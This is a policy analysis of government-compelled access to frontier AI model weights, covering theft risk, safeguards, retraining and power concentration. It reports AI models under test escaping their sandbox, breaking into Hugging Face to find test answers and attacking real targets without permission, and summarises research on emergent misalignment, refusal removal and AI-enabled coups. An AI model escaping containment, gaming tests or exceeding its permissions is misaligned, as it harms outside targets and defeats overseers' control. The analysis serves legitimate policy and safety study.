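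Serving the model exposes the weights to more people. The chips need readable weights in their memory, so an agency with 50 servers would have 50 working copies. The people who operate the servers, repair the hardware and maintain the serving software then matter as much to security as those who guard the stored file. Ordinary users see only the model's answers, so they could not take the weights, but they might train another model on those answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this.

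If the developer released a new version every quarter and the agency wanted each one, the two sides would repeat the process eight times in two years. They would get better at it, but the exception in the developer's defences would become a permanent channel. The developer's engineers would probably also have to explain how to run each version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation can reveal some valuable techniques, so the agency's contractors might learn more than the file contains.

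Disposal involves more people. Drives fail, suppliers take back old servers, and repair contractors handle equipment that once held the weights. An agency that encrypted every stored copy can make those copies unreadable by destroying the keys, but any readable copy that somebody made earlier will stay readable.

An emergency makes all of these stages harder to do well. Agencies normally take months to approve a system for sensitive material. An order with a deadline of a few days would force them to put the weights on whatever system was ready.

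### The arithmetic of a second copy

Nobody knows the true probability of theft, so the figures here are invented. In this example, a laboratory has a 10 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and an agency has a 2 per cent chance. The laboratory's chance of going two years without a theft is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so its risk of theft over the two years is 19 per cent.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the combined risk for several holders is one minus the product of each holder's chance of keeping its copy safe.

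| Who holds the weights | Chance of no theft in two years | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 0.90² = 0.81 | 19 per cent |
| Laboratory and agency | (0.90 × 0.98)² = 0.78 | 22 per cent |
| Agency only | 0.98² = 0.96 | 4 per cent |
| Laboratory and five licensees at 10 per cent each | 0.90¹² = 0.28 | 72 per cent |

The agency in this example is five times safer than the laboratory, yet giving it a copy still raises the total risk from 19 to 22 per cent. Any second copy adds risk, however well its holder guards it, unless the transfer also makes the first copy safer. A government at war might reasonably accept this modest rise, but the 22 per cent figure assumes that the agency is ready from the first day. If a rushed installation left the agency as exposed as the laboratory for the first year, the total would be about 29 per cent.

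The 4 per cent figure looks far better, but it would be very hard to achieve. The laboratory would have to stop using the model, which would end its sales, and the state would probably owe compensation for all of them. The laboratory would also have to find every copy it had. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that researchers still sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, though this is becoming less common. If the laboratory kept one working copy with the same yearly risk as before, the total would return to 22 per cent.

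Sharing the weights with five other firms is by far the worst option in the table. This result depends on the assumption that those firms are no better at security than the laboratory, which seems fair for firms that receive the weights at short notice.

### Shared suppliers and choosy thieves

All of these sums assume that a theft from one holder doesn't change the chance of a theft from another. But real organisations buy from the same cloud companies, chip makers and software firms, so an attack on one supplier can expose several of them. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program from SolarWinds. The White House later said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

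If each holder's own risk stays at 10 per cent a year, sharing a supplier makes the 72 per cent figure too high, because some failures would expose all six copies at once rather than separately. Suppose the supplier has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that exposes every copy, and the rest of each holder's risk is independent. The two-year chance of at least one theft then falls to about 53 per cent. If all the risk came from the supplier, the chance would be 19 per cent, the same as for the laboratory alone.

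But a shared supplier can also raise the agency's risk. If the agency moved the only copy onto machines run by that supplier, it would take on the 5 per cent yearly risk on top of its own 2 per cent. Its two-year risk would then be about 13 per cent instead of 4.

Thieves also choose their targets, so a foreign intelligence service that failed to get into the agency would try the laboratory next, and one with six holders to choose from would start with the weakest. If any of the five licensees has much worse security than the laboratory, 72 per cent may be too low after all.

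### The case for government custody

The state's best argument is that a company cannot do everything that protecting weights requires. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that foreign states' operations may exceed what even the richest companies can counter alone, and that only governments have the necessary legal powers and intelligence. An intelligence agency may learn about a planned theft by spying on the thieves, whereas a company usually has to find traces on its own network. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, also describes the developers as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage.

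Security clearances give agencies another advantage. Investigators look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct far more thoroughly than most employers can. US law also lets agencies use lie detectors, which it generally bars private employers from using, though the tests may not be reliable. An official who leaks classified weights would also face a serious criminal charge.

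Isolated networks are probably the most useful protection because they stop most remote attacks. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants laboratories to isolate their systems too, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. But *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that such measures could slow model development. An agency can tolerate a slow, awkward system more easily because it only wants to use the model, while a laboratory has to let researchers change it every day and serve it to millions of customers. So part of the agency's advantage comes from doing less with the weights, and that advantage would shrink if the agency began retraining the model or offering it to dozens of departments.

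The laboratory also has more to steal than an agency with a copy of one model would, unless the agency had demanded an unreleased one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest danger is the theft of unreleased models, and Banerjee agrees that these are worth the most if they can speed up the thief's own AI research. Lohn points out that developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws.

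These sources make a strong case for the government to help protect the weights, but they do not propose that it take them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and The Cipher Brief both want agencies to share classified warnings with developers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly treats laboratories' security as a national responsibility. In the invented example, if the agency's help cut the laboratory's yearly risk from 10 to 8 per cent, the two-year risk would fall to about 15 per cent. If the agency took a copy in return for that help, the two-year risk would be about 19 per cent, almost the same as before the help.

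### What agencies have lost

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles records on US government staff, disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation files on about 21.5 million people. Lohn lists the theft among Chinese operations. The files were on an unclassified network, so the breach is poor evidence about how well an agency would guard weights on a classified one. But it does weaken the argument that security clearances would help protect the weights, because the files described people's debts, relatives abroad and psychological treatment, details a foreign intelligence service would want before approaching somebody with access to the weights.

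The loss of hacking tools by the National Security Agency and the CIA is a much closer comparison. Like weights, the tools were digital files, valuable because they were secret, and cleared staff guarded them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools. In May 2017 North Korean hackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

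In 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools from a closed internal network. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017, about a year later. The agency's internal reviewers found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that there were no effective controls on removable drives. They estimated that Schulte could have taken as much as 34 terabytes, about 20 times the size of Kimi K3. They also admitted that if he had quietly given the material to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

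More recent breaches mostly affected unclassified systems. Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 State Department emails in 2023 through a failure at Microsoft, and got into Treasury computers in 2024 through another supplier, which provided remote support software. The federal cybersecurity agency has been short of staff after layoffs, according to Lohn, and has suffered from repeated government shutdowns.

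Some agencies could therefore guard weights against foreign hackers better than a laboratory can, but they have not shown that they can stop a determined insider. An order that sent weights to an ordinary civilian department would probably leave them less secure than they were at the laboratory.

### What laboratories have lost

The laboratories' own record is shorter and not much more reassuring. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company's AI systems worked, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how Hacktron, a security startup, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, and concludes that a state could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. A thief who gets into an employee's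 account may not get past the controls on weights, but a foreign state would have far more time and money than a startup.

In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key that gave them unauthorized use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

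In the most alarming case, AI models carried out the attack without human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programs, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

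OpenAI had several chances to stop its models from breaking into Hugging Face. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that models had taken administrator-level control of the software that supplied their programs. The responders took that software offline, made repairs and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The next day the models reached the internet through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running their own code on its live systems and downloading four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public.

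The models were searching for test answers rather than weights, so the incident does not prove that a thief could have taken OpenAI's models. Still, OpenAI took eleven days to notice that the models had reached the internet, which is worrying because a thief needs only minutes to copy a model's weights if there is no limit on outgoing data. The incident also makes RAND's levels harder to interpret. A criminal gang with a model this capable might manage attacks that once required a state, in which case protections that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer do so.

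The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had similar trouble within weeks. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times in late July, with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets without permission, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, along with three from its own testing, partly to "a failure of operational security". An agency that took a copy of a powerful model for cyber work would have to contain it as well as keep thieves out, and would probably have less experience doing so than the developer.

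Neither the agencies' nor the laboratories' records are good enough to give a reliable estimate of the yearly risk of theft. Agencies have been targets for decades and laboratories for only a few years, and both have reasons to keep quiet about thefts they discover. However, weights have leaked after developers gave copies to others. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began giving copies to approved researchers. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company guarded its model like a frontier secret.

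### Using the model where it already is

If officials use or test the model at the company that holds it, no second copy is needed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would station independent examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon places its own staff in weapons factories. In the invented example, keeping the model at the company would leave the risk of theft near 19 per cent.

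The figure would not stay at exactly 19, because every new account gives thieves another target. But a stolen account is much less serious than a stolen weights file. Anthropic could shut out the contractors who misused Mythos Preview as soon as it found out about them, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

Access in place, where officials use the model without taking a copy of the weights, has two disadvantages for the state. The developer might see what officials ask the model, although a dedicated system that the developer cannot enter would reduce this problem. A foreign service could also still steal the weights from the laboratory, however careful the agency is, so access in place works best when the government also helps the laboratory improve its security.

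A state would still need its own copy of the weights if its data must stay on an isolated network, or if a wartime attack or a dispute with the developer could cut off its access. It might also need one if the developer refused to make a change the government had lawful authority to demand. Otherwise, convenience is a poor reason to make another copy, because each copy gives thieves another target.

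An agency that needs a model on its own machines may not need the most valuable one. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the material. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own equipment, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. A government could install a similar model on its isolated networks now, without an order and without secret weights that could be stolen. It would then need to compel a transfer only for work the open model could not do well enough.

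If the main worry is a lost connection, the agency could hold an encrypted copy of the closed model and run it only when the connection fails. Until then, the weights would stay encrypted on the agency's servers, and far fewer people could access them. The agency would still have to replace the copy as new versions came out and test it occasionally to make sure staff could start it in an emergency.

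## How compulsion affects safeguards and safety testing

Even if an agency kept its copy of a model safe from theft, that copy could be more dangerous than the developer's. The developer uses contract terms, filters and training as safeguards against misuse. The extent to which these safeguards remain depends on whether the state uses the model on the developer's servers, runs its own copy or orders retraining.

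### What survives a transfer

Contract terms are the safeguard most likely to remain formally in force under compulsion. An agency that uses a model through a rated order normally accepts the developer's regular terms. If the agency takes a copy of the model, those terms may still bind it, but the developer can no longer see whether it complies. Retraining the model does not change the contract, so officials could have a model that no longer refuses to help with mass surveillance even though the contract still forbids that use.

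Filters and misuse monitoring run on the developer's systems, so a copy of the weights does not include them. They still apply when officials use the model through those systems, unless the state orders the developer to switch them off. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often filters block answers. When a range of models were given 221 military questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank answer to about 13 per cent of them, probably because of a filter, while most other models returned none. In a copy without the filter, only the model's training could have prevented an answer to those questions.

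Losing the developer's monitoring may matter more. A developer that sees millions of conversations can notice a user repeatedly rewording a request to get around a refusal, and can fix the weakness for every customer. An agency sees only its own users' requests, although it knows who those users are and can discipline or prosecute them.

A model's trained limits are part of its weights, so they remain whether a government uses the model in place or copies it. Retraining could remove them, and a study by FitzGerald and colleagues shows why a military might want to do that. US Army veterans wrote realistic questions that models might refuse as unsafe, and the researchers tested 31 public models on them. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, about two-thirds, while GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 per cent and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent. Because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused,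 these figures exaggerate the difficulty for ordinary military work. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models.

### How easily refusals weaken

EdgeRunner had tuned one of its own models for military work, but the model still refused 97 per cent of the questions. After the researchers altered it to suppress refusals, it answered about 70 per cent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by only 2 per cent on average. The model was small, but the result suggests that a government holding the weights could remove many refusals without the developer's help.

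Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retrained eight fairly small chat models on harmless data, including general instructions, coding tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They tested each of the 138 new versions on 288 harmful requests, and in 84 versions the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the requests before retraining, while its new versions trained on general instructions or coding tasks complied with between 34 and 84 per cent.

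Training on the mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, but in one model, OLMo-2-13B, mathematics training raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial damage from mathematics training in Llama 3.1 8B, which had kept its refusals in the tests by Cao and colleagues. It also presents a training method that preserves refusals much better than the standard one. A careful developer could therefore limit the damage, but an agency has to test each retrained version because harmless-looking training data doesn't guarantee that the model will be safe.

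Cao and colleagues also found that a simple classifier fitted to each original model's internal activity could still separate harmful from harmless requests in every retrained version. The training had weakened the refusals without erasing this distinction, so a developer might be able to restore the refusals fairly easily.

### Training that changes more than its target

Retraining can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for human eradication. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the rate at about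 20 per cent in GPT-4o and 50 per cent in GPT-4.1.

Other kinds of bad data have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the larger Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran lowered the rate to between 21 and 24 per cent.

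A government that wanted fewer refusals would not normally train a model on insecure code or bad financial advice, so these rates poorly predict what its order would do. Domingues and colleagues compared most of their harmful datasets with versions that gave good answers to the same questions, and those versions caused almost no emergent misalignment. Competent answers to military questions might be similarly safe, although this is less certain for answers that help a commander kill people than for sound medical advice.

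The purpose stated in the training data matters too. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like the training examples. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

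An order to retrain a model for lawful military work resembles the teaching example more than the original example. The resulting model might behave well in general tests but badly in situations that resemble its military training, which is where the military would use it.

Mixing good data into training can hide misalignment from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in standard tests, but 22.3 per cent of the time when instructed to format its answers as code. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples, which brought the rate with the same formatting instruction down to 0.41 per cent. Later correction can therefore work well, even if it doesn't remove all the misalignment.

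A reviewer may also see nothing wrong with the data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on incorrect answers to mathematics problems. Slightly wrong answers made 4 per cent of its responses to unrelated questions misaligned, while the most absurd answers made over 60 per cent misaligned. They then trained models on false versions of news events, and these models were most misaligned when their internal activity still represented the true version as true. An automated filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of each false-news dataset, though it caught most examples of openly harmful advice.

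An intelligence agency could run into this problem if it trained a model to maintain a cover story. The degree of misalignment would depend on how the agency wrote the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events when the data described a coherent world in which the false version was true than when the data only contained instructions to assert that version.

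All these percentages are less precise than they look. Domingues and colleagues point out that the results depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the grading thresholds, and that many studies use only about 50 questions or fewer. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They found that models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways. An agency should therefore not accept a retrained model because of one reassuring score.

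### Who tests a compelled model

If misbehaviour appears only in situations that resemble the training data, testers need to know what that data contained. If an agency retrains a model on classified material, the developer's staff may not be allowed to see the data. The agency's staff can see it but know the model less well.

A developer's published safety framework would not fill this gap. Frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describe how a company tests for dangerous abilities and what protections it intends to apply. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. But an agency that has copied and retrained a model has not committed to following one. If the developer does the retraining under orders, its framework might still call for tests, but the state could set a deadline too short for the developer to complete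 them.

Defence and intelligence agencies have their own rules under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It requires them to test AI systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerable" means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. A model with serious emergent misalignment ought to fail these tests. However, the four properties mainly concern whether a system does what its commanders want. The list does not include how much a model could help a malicious user, which developers also test.

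The memorandum gave officials until early October to submit standard test methods for review. Officials have to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn how an agency tested a compelled model. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's approval. This prevents a supplier from shutting off a system that soldiers are using, but a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model already in service would need permission to fix it.

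In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials give different assessments of how much the memorandum changes. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, stresses that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas the new policy moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change but doubts that this White House will respect its own written limits. Both want Congress to stay involved, and Nguyen wants it to fund independent evaluation. Independent evaluation would be particularly useful for a compelled model, because a company acting under protest has less reason to volunteer what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

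The Pentagon's older rules on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), are too narrow to fill the gap. They cover the testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so they would not normally cover a model that summarises intelligence or looks for software flaws. They also lack specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days. Congress has been considering its own rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate version's final passage as uncertain.

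The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the obvious civilian alternative. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Testers who answer to the officials behind an order would find it hard to tell them that the resulting model was unsafe. Outsiders cannot easily check the centre's work either. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the administration's new process for AI guardrails remained confidential.

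### Whether developers become less candid

A developer that reports a dangerous ability may give the government grounds for an order. The cryptography research fits this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses they had found, and the NSA reportedly asked them to pause. The June order against Anthropic fits less well because Amazon's researchers found the bypass. It may still make developers more cautious about which outsiders they let test their models.

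Developers do not appear to have published less bad news after June 2026, which suggests that this fear was not strong. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in that included its staff's mistakes. Anthropic admitted that its security would not stop the most capable states, and both companies announced their cryptographic discoveries.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Anthropic redacted caveats about its security controls, and both companies withheld their cryptographic methods, but they had good security reasons to do so whether or not they feared an order. Outsiders cannot count the findings a company never publishes or tell whether it has stopped testing for some abilities. The public record therefore suggests that compulsion does not silence developers, but it may still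 make them selective about what they test for and disclose.

Contract rules may put more pressure on a developer's public position than on its test results. The law firm alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) highlights an instruction in NSPM-11 to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A developer that repeatedly refused to let its model control weapons because the model was too unreliable might reasonably wonder whether those refusals counted as such a pattern.

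Developers do not necessarily object to orders based on test results. According to Rozenshtein, days before the June order Amodei proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A company would have less to fear from publishing a finding if it knew in advance which findings would lead to an order.

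### Losing researchers

Forced retraining might drive away the people best able to test the retrained model. jhallard predicts that senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, would be among the first to leave because the order would affect their work most directly. Those who stayed would spend more effort on documents that protect them from blame and less on raising problems early. Senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic after disagreements about safety, which is some precedent, but no known forced retraining has tested the prediction.

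There is only limited evidence of how excluding foreign researchers affects work on safeguards. The June order kept Anthropic's foreign employees off its newest models for at least two weeks, but the company still trained a filter against the reported bypass before Fable 5 returned. The exclusion may have slowed that work. Retraining the model itself would probably have needed more of the excluded staff.

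Rozenshtein also worries that such controls would make it very difficult for American developers to attract foreign researchers. That effect would take years to appear, so a two-week ban provides little evidence about it. Classified work could cause a similar problem sooner. jhallard expects security clearances to divide a developer's workforce and obstruct communication, which would make it harder for a researcher who noticed odd behaviour in one version of a model to warn a colleague working on another.

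### Stricter testing and looser limits

Compulsion can also make models safer. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, but a state can require every developer to run the same tests. The state can also supply knowledge that companies lack. For example, only people with the right clearances can check whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons matches a secret design.

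President Biden's reporting rules under the Defense Production Act gave officials more information and left the models' safeguards alone. By contrast, nobody had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, according to Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*.

Some defensive work needs looser safeguards, as Hugging Face found when those on commercial models hampered its analysis of the July break-in. But the state can often get what it needs without retraining the model. If a filter causes the refusals, the developer can switch it off for approved users, much as Anthropic loosened its safeguards for Mythos 5.

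The developer needs to retrain the model only when the trained limits themselves block lawful work. Even then, the developer could make a separate version for that work and keep the original for everything else. Testers could compare the two, and officials could go back to the original if the new version misbehaved.

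## Who would hold dangerous capabilities afterwards

A government that takes a model also changes who can use its most dangerous abilities. If a government uses emergency powers to intervene when a developer trains a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, the state might end up with the only copy, hold one copy while the developer keeps another, or license several firms to hold the weights.

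### Three outcomes for a hacking model

| Who holds the model | Who can use it | Who can refuse a use | Who can see misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state alone | Agencies and the contractors they approve | Officials and operators, or a court if somebody brings a case | The agency's own managers and inspectors, and legislators with clearance |
| The state and the developer | Agencies and the developer's customers | Officials for the state's copy; the developer for its own service | The agency for its copy; the developer for its own service |
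| Several licensed firms | Customers of any licensee, including agencies | Each firm, for its own customers | Each firm, for its own customers, and a regulator if it collects their reports |

If only the state holds the model, a hospital that wants its software checked has to ask an agency, which may keep the flaws it finds secret so that it can use them. The NSA used the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack for years before it told Microsoft. But far fewer people could use the model to attack the hospital.

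When the developer keeps its copy, the hospital can still buy help. The developer's staff can look for attackers among its customers but cannot see what the agency does. The developer can refuse an agency's request, but the agency can then use its own copy, so a refusal matters mainly for new versions and technical help.

Licensing gives defenders the widest choice of supplier. It also makes each firm's refusal less effective, because an official can take the work to another licensee, much as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. Monitoring is also harder, because an attacker could map a network with one firm's service and write the code to break in with another's. Neither firm would see the whole attack unless they shared records.

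### The argument for state control

Two commentators argued for state control during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson started from Amodei's comparison of selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have an incentive to destroy the company. The economics writer Noah Smith agreed in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, arguing that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force.

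Applied to the hacking model, their argument is that the state should control it because the model is a weapon, weapons belong under public authority, and the people who run the developer do not answer to the public.

Smith calls AI agents weapons because they can carry out an attack as well as explain one. For example, an agent might send military units false warnings that they are under attack. According to notes on Patel (2026), *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI resembles industrialisation more than a bomb, because it has thousands of uses. He argues that free societies regulated particular dangerous uses of industry and did not give governments a right to requisition factories. American law does let presidents seize some factories in wartime, so Patel oversimplifies the history, but his point about general usefulness is a good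 one.

Whether the hacking model is a weapon depends partly on whether someone has its weights or can only use it through a public service. A programmer who asks a public model such as Fable 5 to check some code is using a tool. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so the weights are much closer to a weapon than the public service.

The claim that weapons belong under public authority is easier to accept, but it does not settle who should hold them. Noahpinion points out that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Yet private companies build missiles and fighter aircraft under laws that restrict whom they can supply. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, wants officials to supervise developers much as they do banks, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026). In an emergency, he would have the government use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to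 computing power but leave the companies in private hands.

Smith could answer that a missile maker cannot easily use its own products, whereas a developer can run the hacking model on its own servers whenever it likes. This difference justifies much closer supervision than banks receive, but it does not obviously justify a transfer, because inspectors could watch the developer's servers without taking the weights.

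The complaint about accountability is the strongest part of the case. Amodei wanted the final say over some military uses of Claude, and Stratechery objects that nobody elected him. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, also argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the armed forces. Companies answer to courts, customers and regulators, and their staff can resign, but the public cannot vote their executives out.

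But voters can only judge what they can see. An intelligence agency would probably keep its hacking work secret, and the Commerce Department did not explain its reasoning even when it stopped a public product in June. Patel thinks neither private companies nor the Pentagon are qualified to look after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Thompson's own remedy for AI surveillance is new laws and stronger oversight, which could bind both agencies and developers, regardless of who held the weights.

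Much of the argument is also a prediction about how states will behave. Thompson writes that an independent power structure "simply isn't tolerable" to the United States, and Smith says that no state, democratic or otherwise, would accept one. The prediction may well be right, but the same reasoning would excuse a dictator who seized a model, so it doesn't show that a seizure is a good idea.

A person can also consistently support a law that applies to every AI developer and object when an official punishes one of them over a contract. The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had favoured government control of AI and then opposed the Pentagon. Robert Wiblin, who supports Anthropic in the dispute, rejects the charge of hypocrisy.

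### The argument from seizure of power

The first argument against a transfer is that an agency with its own copy of the model can ignore or remove the developer's limits on it, which leaves one fewer obstacle for officials who want to misuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concludes that a small group, or even one person, could stage a coup using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

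The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently need soldiers to use force for them and civil servants to run the government, and both can refuse. A leader with a large enough AI workforce would depend on them much less, especially if the AI obeyed only that leader. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone might build a hard-to-detect loyalty into a model, or that a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

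Exclusive access is the danger most relevant to the hacking model. An intelligence service that wanted to hack the phones of every opposition politician would normally need a large team, and any member might refuse or talk to a journalist. With the model, it might need only a handful of people. Helping a government stay in power this way seems much easier than staging a coup, which would still require control of troops and buildings.

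Defenders of state control can reply that the developer's limits were never much of a check. Anthropic's two disputed bans, for instance, were only contractual. This reply works for contract terms but less well for refusals trained into the model, which officials cannot remove by themselves without the weights.

They can also point to other checks on officials, including courts, legislators, inspectors and the duty of soldiers to disobey unlawful orders. These matter more than any company's usage policy. But they depend on somebody learning about the abuse, which is less likely when a model has replaced most of the team who could have witnessed it.

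A harder objection is that company executives could seize power too. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the research group that published the report, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. Smith imagines a future in which a few technology executives rule as warlords. Leaving the only copy of a powerful model with its developer therefore reduces the danger from officials but not from the developer.

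Several holders are safer than one in this respect, because no group has exclusive access. This helps only if the holders are independent. If the state could withdraw licences at will, it could favour the firms that asked the fewest questions. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within a project. Spreading the weights among five firms would not stop one firm's chief executive from secretly using that firm's copy.

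A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, raises another danger. People who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust it to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it, so they might make it easier for a misaligned model, one with harmful aims of its own, to take power from them. This requires a model far more capable than one that is merely good at hacking.

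On balance, the argument is a strong reason not to let one small group hold such a model without outside scrutiny, but it is not a reason to prefer private owners to the state in every case. In the worst version of state control, the state would hold the only copy of the model, use it in secret and order its refusals removed.

### How rival states might respond

Foreign governments would also react to a transfer. Most writing on this subject concerns superintelligence, so it applies only partly to a model whose special strength is hacking. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Several authors respond to that recommendation.

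In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act to channel AI chips into a desert compound. China could see the compound by satellite and would not wait to learn whether the project succeeded. It might spy on the project, tamper with the weights or training data, attack the power supply, or bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such attacks to deter any state from seeking a monopoly, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

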